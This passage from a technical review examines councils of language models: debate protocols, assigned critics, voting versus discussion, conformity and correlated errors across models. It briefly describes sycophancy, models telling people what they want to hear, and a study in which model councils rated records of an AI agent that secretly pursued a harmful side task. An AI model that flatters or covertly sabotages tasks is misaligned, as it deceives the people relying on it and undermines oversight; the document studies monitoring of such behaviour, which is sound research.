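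The first guarantee requires that the honest prover can answer every subclaim and that the argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A lower ρ is better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. The patch argument is less stable because one changed group is enough to make the conclusion false, so with ten groups ρ is 10.

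If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's case even when it is true. An honest A would therefore do better to support the patch with overlapping tests, so that the case still holds if any one test is unreliable. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so the protocol shouldn't reward bad arguments even when no stable argument exists.

The theorem is still far from practical use in a council. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096 of the maximum stake in the last round, and the estimator must be precise enough to detect a difference that small. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of this precision and includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The first version of the proof also used a faulty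 definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrected the main theorem.

### Assigned and sincere objections

An assigned critic attacks every claim, so an objection alone is no evidence of a fault. Suppose 20% of patches are faulty, and a sincere reviewer objects to 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 patches, the reviewer objects to 14 faulty ones and 8 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 64%. An assigned critic objects to all 100, so the chance stays at 20% until somebody examines what the critic said.

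Kenton and colleagues compared a single adviser defending its own answer with a debate in which the first debater defended the answer it would have given anyway and the second had to oppose it. An opponent made judges far more likely to notice a wrong answer, but also talked some of them out of right ones. The models chose correctly on 84% of the questions without a hidden text or images, so the opponent was usually arguing against a right answer. Overall, judges were no more accurate with an opponent than with a single adviser, and the weaker judges were less accurate. Compulsory opposition therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

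Assigned critics don't always attack. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, and the researchers had to adjust the prompts and choose more plausible wrong answers to reduce this. Such concessions could be useful to a council. If B is told to attack the patch and admits that it can't find anything wrong, that is better evidence for the patch than silence from a member who was never asked to look.

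Relying on sincere disagreement has the opposite weakness, because two models that make the same mistake have nothing to debate. Competitive debate did improve when Chen and colleagues held it only where the two models' first answers differed, though it still did worse than the collaborative version. But even a perfect judge, who always sided with whichever model was right, would have removed only 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task, because both models made the rest.

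A council could let members object sincerely first, then assign a critic to any important claim that nobody has challenged. The record should mark the critic's objections as assigned. If any unanswered objection defeats a claim, or every objection starts with a strength of 0.5, an assigned critic would lower the standing of sound and faulty claims alike. An assigned objection should therefore count only once it has passed a check, for example if B supplies a call with an empty list that worked before the patch and fails after it.

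## What an exchange of arguments does to members' answers

In a council of peers, the members both argue and judge, whereas a separate judge would only listen to the advocates. Each member reads what the others wrote, keeps or changes its own answer, and then votes. The members could have voted before reading anything, so the discussion is worthwhile only if the later vote is better than the earlier one would have been.

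### The vote before and the vote after

Choi and colleagues compared the two votes with five copies of a small open model on seven tests. The tests covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and picking the more helpful or harmless of two replies. They ran three kinds of debate, each for two, three or five rounds. In the first, every member read all the others' answers. In the second, each member read only some of them. In the third, a central model combined the answers and wrote the update.

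| Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Best of nine debate settings | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Central model, best setting | 66.7 | 60.9 |

For both models, the vote has a higher average than any of the nine debate settings. The central model does worse than a single copy, perhaps because its mistakes replace five separate answers.

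For Qwen, however, almost all of the difference comes from the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99.0% and the best debate setting 76.0%. Averaged over the other six tests, the same debate setting scored 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. The result for Llama is more consistent, with the vote ahead of the best debate setting on six of the seven tests.

Some earlier studies found that debate beat voting. Choi and colleagues suspect that part of debate's advantage came from scoring programs that failed to find the answer in a member's text. When they used the extraction rules of Du and colleagues on school maths, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. They then told members to end with the answer in a fixed format, and the vote scored higher, at 94.0% to debate's 88.7%. With three copies of GPT-4, a stronger but now old model, one round of debate scored within a point of the vote on each of four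 tests.

### Why more rounds of counting add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which members learn only from how many peers gave each answer. A member has a weight for every possible answer and picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If the weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, the member answers correctly with probability 3/5. In each round, it reads all the answers, including its own, and adds 1 to each answer's weight for every member that gave that answer.

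Suppose five members all start with the weights (3, 2). On average, three of their five answers are right and two are wrong, so the weights become (6, 4) and the probability of a right answer stays at 60%. In a single round, the probability can change. If all five are right, the weights become (8, 2) and it rises to 80%. If all five are wrong, the weights become (3, 7) and it falls to 30%. Averaged over all possible rounds, the probability stays at exactly 60%.

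The same holds for any starting weights. Let p be a member's probability of answering correctly and W its total weight, so the right answer has weight pW. If the member reads n answers, np of them are right on average:

expected new probability = (pW + np) / (W + n) = p × (W + n) / (W + n) = p

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The middle step requires the peers to be right as often as the member, on average. This holds when all members are identical and read all the answers. If the members differ but have equal total weights, individual probabilities can change, but the group's average stays constant.

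The theorem is about the average member, and the council's vote can get worse even if the average member doesn't. In the example, a vote over the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the members read each other's answers and update before voting, the vote is right 66.7% of the time. Because they have all read the same five answers, they are more likely to make the same errors, and fewer errors cancel out in the vote.

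### What the theorem leaves out

In this model, B's objection about the empty list counts as one vote, whether B names the call that fails or only says that it disagrees. A real member might follow the objection, see that the patch does change something, and drop its answer even if every other peer shared it. If members did this reliably, they would abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, and their average accuracy would rise from round to round. The theorem therefore rules out a benefit from discussion only for identical members who respond to the count alone.

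Measured accuracy fits the theorem on some tests. On four of the seven, the average accuracy of the Qwen copies moved by about a point or less over five rounds of debate. But on formal logic their average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, the average member scored 54.0% in the first round of debate, whereas a copy answering alone scored 81.4%. That fall is too large to be neutral drift, so either reading the others' work confused the members or the longer prompts caused a technical problem.

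Accuracy can also rise. In the programming council of Pecerskis and Smirnovs, the verdict improved by nine points after members replied to criticism of their solutions, although additional attempts may explain part of the gain. Testing whether the arguments matter requires experiments that change only what members read.

### Peers, unrelated text or a second look

Bertalanič and Fortuna experimented with teams of ten copies of a model. Members of some teams read each other's reasoning, members of others revised their answers alone, and members of others read reasoning about unrelated problems from the same test. If peers' arguments are useful, members who read them should at least do better than those who read the unrelated reasoning.

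The researchers used three small models and two tests. GSM-Hard consists of school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult subjects, including college physics and accounting. The table gives each team's accuracy after three rounds. Its last two columns show how often members who read their peers' reasoning abandoned a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

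| Test and model (%) | Peers' reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
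| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Members do better in every row when they revise alone than when they read their peers' reasoning, though the difference for Llama could be due to chance on both tests. They also do better with unrelated reasoning than with their peers' reasoning in five of the six rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning may have helped a little by showing members how to set out a calculation. Even so, a member that reads nine other attempts at its own problem ought to gain more than one that reads attempts at other problems.

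The last two columns are percentages of different totals. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen repaired 18.9% of its wrong answers and lost 12.9% of its right ones. About 60 in 100 answers were right to begin with, so Qwen repaired about eight answers in every 100 and lost about eight. Bertalanič and Fortuna say the vote is the reason these repairs didn't lead to better verdicts, but there was hardly any net gain in right answers before the vote.

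Models also lose right answers without reading their peers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen lost 6.9% of its right answers when it read its peers, 6.2% when it revised alone and 7.1% when it read unrelated text. Ministral is the clearest case of harm from reading peers. Its teams started at 27.7% on GSM-Hard and fell to 20.7% after reading each other, while the teams that revised alone reached 48.3%.

These were small models, and the program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, so a good objection may have been cut before the other models could read it. A model trained to reason at length did somewhat better. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B rose from 86% to 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate, compared with 87% after revising alone. On GSM-Hard, they fell from 73% to 72%. Each test had only 100 questions, so each of these differences is four questions or fewer.

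### Seeing the answers or the reasons

Members can learn from their peers' answers as well as from their arguments. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two influences. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again from the same first answer under three conditions. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it saw its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

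| Condition | Members that changed their answer (%) | Members that were right (%) | Vote on all 4,900 questions (% right) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

(The columns on members cover only the questions where the copies disagreed.)

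More than a third of members changed their answer when asked again without seeing anything new. A study without this control would have credited the peers with all the changes in the last row and with a nine-point improvement in members' accuracy, though over half of that improvement came from being asked again. Reading the peers' reasoning made individual members 3.7 points more accurate than reconsidering alone. But it did not make the vote more accurate, because it turned 107 wrong verdicts into right ones and 107 right verdicts into wrong ones. It also used 57% more tokens.

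To isolate the peers' influence, Hao and colleagues looked at members that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. After seeing only the peers' answers, 29.3% of them switched to a peer's answer. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 cases, a member kept its answer after seeing only the peers' answers but switched after seeing their reasoning. The arguments must have caused these switches, which introduced slightly more errors (166) than they corrected (146).

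Raw counts like these depend on who had the chance to be corrected. About half of the wrong members in this group had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared right members with wrong ones that had at least one right peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each member's first answer. After seeing only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong members adopted the right one, while 24.4% of the right members adopted a wrong one. Members favoured right answers somewhat, perhaps because the right answer was already their second guess.

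Adding the reasoning raised these figures by between 7 and 8 points each, to 40.4% and 32.1%. The arguments therefore made members easier to persuade but no better at telling a right answer from a wrong one. This is the most direct evidence on what the theorem leaves out. If members had recognised objections that expose an error, the reasoning should have increased good switches much more than bad ones.

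The number of peers on each side had a much larger effect. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues gave members constructed sets of four peer answers and varied how many were right. Members answered correctly 5.6% of the time with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. B, who alone has noticed the problem with the empty list, would therefore probably fail to persuade most of the other members.

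How often models change their answers when they reconsider alone varies a lot between models and prompts. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Anyone measuring what discussion contributes to a council's answers has to run this control with that council's own members and prompts.

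### Agreement on instruction

Members can also say that they agree without changing their answer. Qian (2026) studied this in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, using 50 survey questions with no correct answer, on political and social issues. Two or three models formed opinions separately and then replied to one another. For each reply, the program told the member to look for common ground, told it to stress-test the other's position, or gave neither instruction. The member wrote its reply, reported how far it agreed, and restated its own choice. Some councils used copies of one model, some used different versions of GPT-5.6, and some mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with two open models.

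The instructions largely determined how much agreement members reported. Members strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the council, when told to look for common ground, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to stress-test. Members' labels mostly matched the text of their replies, since a model from outside the council, which saw neither the label nor the instruction, rated the replies the same way in 82% to 92% of cases.

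In two-member debates, members changed their own choices in only 4% to 5% of turns, and 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones. The debates may still have affected members in ways their choices don't show. After a peer pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B, one of the open models, usually rated its own earlier argument "mostly agree" instead of "completely agree", though it kept its choice.

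This result looks like the opposite of the previous one, where members changed their answers readily, but the two studies used different models and kinds of questions. Hao and colleagues selected questions on which copies of an older model had disagreed, so its answers were unstable from the start. Qian used newer models and matters of opinion, where keeping one's position isn't a mistake and a peer can't settle the question by pointing to an error. Qian's study therefore can't show whether members would hold on to a wrong answer in the same way.

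A council shouldn't treat friendly replies as evidence that members have changed their answers. If A concedes B's objection after the chair has asked everyone to find common ground, A may vote just as it would have without the exchange. Likewise, sharp objections may only reflect an instruction to be critical. Asking each member for its current answer after every reply, as Qian did, is a simple way to check whether the answers have changed.

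### Why members conform

*Conformity* means moving toward the group's answer because the group holds it. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch found that participants sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after others had given it. People may conform to fit in, or because they treat other people's answers as evidence.

The second motive can be sensible. Suppose A has to answer yes or no, is right 60% of the time, and three equally accurate peers disagree with it. If their errors are all independent, A's answer has only a 31% chance of being right, and A should switch. But if the three peers are copies of one another that always make the same mistakes, they count as one peer, so A's chance is 50% and it has no reason to switch. A member that treats three copies as three independent peers will therefore give in too easily. Most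 of the experiments above used copies.

The first motive has a counterpart in language models. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. As a result, models develop a habit of telling people what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that it carries over to discussions between models, but their experiment can't distinguish it from a member's reasonable use of its peers' answers. Members may also defer to status. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites findings that members given a high-status persona persuade others more, and that peers who seem capable can override a member's correct reasoning.

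Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of members adopted their peers' most common answer in the main experiment. This figure may overstate conformity, because in parts of the study it counts every member whose answer matches the most common one, including those that held it from the start. The comparison with members that revised alone is more informative. On MMLU-Hard, the share of Qwen's ten copies that gave the most common answer rose from 87.2% to 90.1% when they read each other's answers and fell to 81.7% when they revised alone. The teams that agreed more were also six points less accurate.

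Exchanging arguments may make larger models less accurate too. In a smaller test on GSM-Hard, teams of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached 96.5% agreement after three rounds, and no team changed its answer in the last round. They were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% for teams whose members revised alone. A council that stops when its members agree would have stopped early, on the less accurate set of answers.

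### Protecting right answers

If discussion fails because right answers get lost as easily as wrong ones get corrected, the obvious remedy is to protect the right ones. Choi and colleagues first tried this with an answer key. As soon as a member gave the right answer, the program locked it for the rest of the session. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9% on the seven tests, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote. The method can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key. The result also overstates the benefit of discussion and is best read as an upper limit, because wrong members get a new attempt every round and keep only their successes.

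The researchers used the majority in place of an answer key. In one version, a member kept its answer if it matched the majority of the previous round. In another, each member had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Both raised the average after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the vote. The rules seem to work by making the debate behave more like a vote. They would not help B, because if A and C accept the patch, the first rule lets them keep their answers whatever B has found.

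### Sharing confidence and starting from different answers

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each member gives a confidence from 0 to 10 with its answer, and members give more weight to more confident answers. Suppose that in the earlier example the three right answers have an average weight of 0.8 and the two wrong ones 0.5. The weights then go from (3, 2) to (5.4, 3), and the probability of a right answer rises from 60% to 64%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected probability of a right answer rises whenever confident answers are more likely to be right.

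Small models don't meet that condition without help. In the first round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores were at the maximum, and the scores were only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models by rewarding them for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy.

Their other change is to sample ten first answers instead of five, then pick five that include as many different ones as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one member starts with the right answer. The share of questions where at least one did rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama.

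The table shows results averaged over six tests. The control model in the fifth row was trained to combine answers but got no reward for accurate confidence.

| Method (average accuracy on six tests, %) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Diverse first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
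| Diverse first answers, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Diverse first answers and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both changes raise debate's score from below the vote's to above it, which the majority rules failed to do. The lead is small, roughly 2 points for the combination, but it also held on two tests that the training had not covered. On one of them, a set of very hard science questions, Llama with trained confidence scored 35.2% and the vote scored 29.0%.

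The comparison doesn't show whether the discussion caused the gain. The trained members may have become better at answering alone, which a vote over their first answers would have tested. The diverse debates also used ten first answers and several rounds of revision, so a fair vote would have needed more compute too.

Selecting for variety can also hide which answer was most common. Suppose that six of ten samples give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one. A vote over all ten picks the right answer. But the most varied five contain each answer once, so members have to work out which is right from the arguments alone. This may be why, with both models, diverse first answers alone scored about 2 points below the vote on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Variety probably helps most on hard questions, where the most common answer is often wrong.

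### Reading less, and reading for errors

A council can also limit what its members read. When Bertalanič and Fortuna showed each Qwen copy messages from two peers instead of nine, the cost fell by more than half on both tests. Accuracy stayed within a point of its level with nine peers and was still lower than when the copies revised their answers alone.

General warnings don't seem to be enough. The prompt in that experiment already told members to evaluate their peers' reasoning carefully because "they may be wrong". Making members less responsive to their peers doesn't work either. When Hao and colleagues tried this regardless of whether the peers were right, it suppressed good switches along with bad ones, and they detected no gain in accuracy.

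*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses a more selective rule aimed at reducing blind conformity. Under its prompt, members must work through the key steps again before they look at any peer's answer. They may then consider an objection only if it identifies a particular number, formula or factual claim as wrong. A member that receives no peer responses must recheck the step it is least sure of.

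In the patch review, A would first trace what the function does with an empty list and then read B's objection. The objection qualifies because it names the call that now fails. C's vote for the patch would carry no weight by itself. This procedure is much closer to what people expect of a discussion than the counting in the theorem. But it still relies on A to judge whether the step is wrong, and in the GPT-4o experiment, members who read each other's reasoning judged this poorly. If someone can run the disputed call, the result should decide the point, whether or not A is persuaded.

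## Choosing the members

Many of the experiments on discussion used copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies may help, but how much depends on how often they fail on the same questions and how good each one is.

### The effective number of votes

Give each member a score of 1 for every question it gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right. The correlation r between two members' scores is 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if one member's failures are no guide to the other's. If n equally accurate members all have the same pairwise correlation, the share of wrong votes has a variance of

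v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

where v is the variance of one member's score. For independent members the variance would be v / n. The council's votes therefore vary as much as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent members. This *effective number of votes* comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces its use for correlated voters to papers by Boland and Ladha. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7 votes. As the council grows, the number approaches 1 / r, so at this correlation even a hundred members are worth less than two.

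The effective number describes variance and doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Suppose that five members are each right 70% of the time, always agree on half of the questions and err independently on the other half. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and a majority vote is right 76.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% if all their errors were independent.

Copies of one model do worse than this example. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among samples from the same model, so five copies are worth between 1.0 and 1.6 independent votes.

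### How much different models overlap

The largest study of whether models make the same mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

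This measure differs from r, which only counts whether two members fail on the same question. Both matter for a vote. If A and C give different wrong answers, B's right answer can still tie with theirs, but if they give the same wrong answer, they outvote B.

Papers from 2026 express the overlap in votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough estimates of unknown quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts.

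| Task and source | Members | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 models from 7 companies | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Better reply (Hossain and colleagues) | 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Better reply (Hossain and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Better reply (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 leading and 5 small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
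| Rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 30 answers at the correlation between different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

(The last figure follows from the formula. Forecast errors are bound to overlap, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong at once.)

Agreement among such models is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same quality would almost never all have given the same wrong answer. The reference answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But even on sentence pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

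Choosing members from different companies does little to reduce the correlation between them. In Kohli's study, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three pairs that overlapped most were all from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

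It isn't clear why the best models' errors overlap so much. The models may have learned from similar data, or the few questions they still get wrong may be hard for any model. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which all good models would "fail" in the same way. Such mistakes explained little in the estimation study, where removing suspect items changed the shared error by about 5%. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each item, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one of the two tests.

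The correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07, which is why the council of 11 has the most effective votes in the table. But it was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the council of three leading models. The small models erred on different questions largely because they made so many mistakes. On a second test, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the larger council came first, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Independence therefore seems to help most when the members are of similar quality.

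### When only a minority is right

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but according to the study, no voting rule can recover those correct answers without an answer key.

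That conclusion may overstate what the group knows. If a question has four options, at least one of 15 independent random guesses will be right 98.7% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found signs of this effect on hard science questions. When the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, they all failed on the same 12.7% of the questions.

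If every member of a council gets a question wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can get it right, whether it uses a vote, a judge or a program that sends each question to a single model. The share of such questions therefore limits the accuracy of these methods. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 competition-style maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

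Correlations can miss such cases because they only compare two members at a time. Suppose that on every patch either all three of A, B and C are wrong or exactly one is, and that the four possible patterns are equally common. Each member is then wrong on half of the patches, every pair has a correlation of 0, and the majority is wrong on 25% of patches. Now suppose that either nobody is wrong or exactly two members are, again with four equally common patterns. The individual error rates and correlations are the same, but the majority is wrong on 75% of patches. The formula gives three effective votes in both cases.

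A council that writes a new answer can in principle exceed the ceiling, and a council that examines objections can side with the only member who is right. But a lone member usually fails to persuade the others, as in the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues.

### Three small models in a chat room

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) report a more encouraging result for discussion in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They applied a procedure that had worked with groups of people to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, three small models from different companies.

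Each model first answered a question privately and wrote a short justification. One model from each company then joined a simulated chat room, where it could see its own answer and justification but not the others'. The three models spoke once per round in random order, for at most ten rounds, with instructions to deliberate and try to reach consensus. Messages were as short as those of the people in the original studies, with a target of about seven words in three of the four tasks. The chat ended when all three models declared the same value, which happened in 1,241 of 1,244 groups. Each model then read the transcript and answered privately again, except in the forecasting task.

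In the first task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs. In the second, they rated 100 papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which had chosen half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. In the third, they rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was in records of 50 office tasks. The agent had secretly pursued a harmful side task in half of them. In the fourth, the models forecast the 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 World Cup before each round took place.

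In all four tasks, a group's consensus was more accurate than the average of its three first answers. The table gives the size of the improvement as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the spread of the values compared.

| Task | Groups compared | Effect within groups (*d*) | Effect in resampled crowds (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks in a jar | 167 | 0.40 | 4.75 |
| Paper review | 600 | 0.25 | 6.71 |
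| Hidden harmful behaviour | 149 | 0.30 | 4.30 |
| World Cup | 175 | 0.29 | 3.32 |

The very large values in the last column come from a different comparison. For the jars, the researchers repeatedly drew 36 individual estimates and 12 consensus estimates at random and averaged each set. These averages barely vary from one draw to the next, so even a modest difference between the two methods is large compared with their spread. A *d* of 6.71 is therefore not evidence that discussion greatly changed the models' judgement, because it reflects how stable the averages were.

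The within-group column matters most. If the differences follow a bell curve, effects of 0.25 to 0.40 mean that the consensus beats the group's average in about 60% to 66% of groups. On the jars, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. When results were averaged over all groups, consensus did better on 19 of the 25 records with harmful behaviour and 31 of the 44 World Cup questions.

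In all three tasks that asked individual models for private answers after the chat, those answers were also more accurate than their first ones. They were even more accurate than the consensus in the jar task, while in the other two tasks the models mostly repeated the agreed value.

Hearing the others' reasons seems to have helped, at least for the jars. When the models could see each other's estimates but not talk, they improved on their first answers, and the chat improved on that by about as much again (*d* = 0.24 for each step). The study did not test models reconsidering alone, which accounted for much of the apparent benefit of discussion in the GPT-4o experiment. It also compared the consensus only with averages. One wild estimate distorts an average of three, so part of the benefit may have come from ignoring outliers, which taking the median would do without a chat.

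The analysis of harmful behaviour covers only the harmful records, because the models rated all the harmless ones as fairly safe from the start. Any rise in suspicion therefore counts as an improvement. Discussion doesn't seem to have caused false alarms, since the highest average rating of a harmless record was 2.7 out of 10 before it and 2.8 after.

For the World Cup, the researchers also compared the models with prices on Polymarket, a betting market. The councils' forecasts did not differ significantly from the market's, although the models had no news and their training had ended before the tournament draw. With only 44 questions, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The average of the models' independent forecasts wasn't clearly worse than the market either (p = 0.067).

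### Copies gain nothing, and one member often does better

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues report two limits. The first is that the members had to be different models. When three copies of one model discussed the jars, the effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 depending on the model, compared with 0.48 in an equally large sample of mixed groups. On paper review, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.10 for copies and was 0.26 for mixed groups. None of the six effects for copies was statistically significant. This is consistent with the martingale result for identical members and makes it less likely that the mixed groups improved only because they had a second look.

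The second limit is that a model working alone beat the mixed council in three of the four tasks. The average of Gemini's private answers was more accurate than the mixed consensus on the jars and the World Cup, and the average of Claude's was more accurate on paper review. Claude also came first at spotting harmful behaviour, but its lead could be due to chance. Gemini, the best model on the jars, was the worst at this task.

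Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best, so a mixed council is a safe choice. This argument is good for a one-off question of an unfamiliar kind, but weaker for a recurring task such as reviewing patches, because a test on past cases can show which member is best. All three models were also small, so the study doesn't show whether leading models, which share more of their errors, would gain as much from discussion.

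### Several answers from the best model

Studies of combining written answers disagree in a similar way. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a prompt, passed all the answers to the next layer of models, and repeated this until a final model wrote the reply. Using only open models, their system had a win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

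In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether mixing different models was responsible for the improvement. Their variant, Self-MoA, used the same procedure but combined six answers from the best model, WizardLM, instead of one from each of six different models. The same chair, Qwen1.5-110B, combined the answers in both cases. The mixture had a win rate of 59.1%, and Self-MoA had 65.7%. WizardLM alone had 53.1%, and the weakest member of the mixture had 25.4%.

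They explain the result as a trade-off between the members' average accuracy and the variety of their answers. Across more than 70 combinations of models and settings on each of three tests, the final answers improved with both. But for comparable changes, accuracy had 1.4 to 3.2 times the effect of variety, depending on the test. Adding a weaker model for the sake of variety can therefore make the final answers worse.

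Mixing models did slightly better on one combined test of general knowledge, code and maths, for which Li and colleagues had a specialist model in each field. The best mixture scored 60.0%, against 59.7% for six answers from the best all-rounder. Repeated answers scored 62.7% when each question was matched by type to the right specialist. In another test, with two models of nearly equal quality, a mixture scored 70.7%, while repeated answers from each model alone scored 69.0% and 71.3%. Chen, using newer models, reports that a diverse group beats repeated answers when the quality is the same.

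Self-MoA's success with copies is compatible with the chat-room result because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues found that combining several answers was clearly better than using one. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that a discussion among copies did no better than the average of their answers. Together, the studies suggest that a council of copies should combine its answers without discussing them.

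### Teams that fall short of their expert

If a mixed council contains an expert, the other members should ideally use its expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in teams of four models that exchanged messages for four rounds and then voted.

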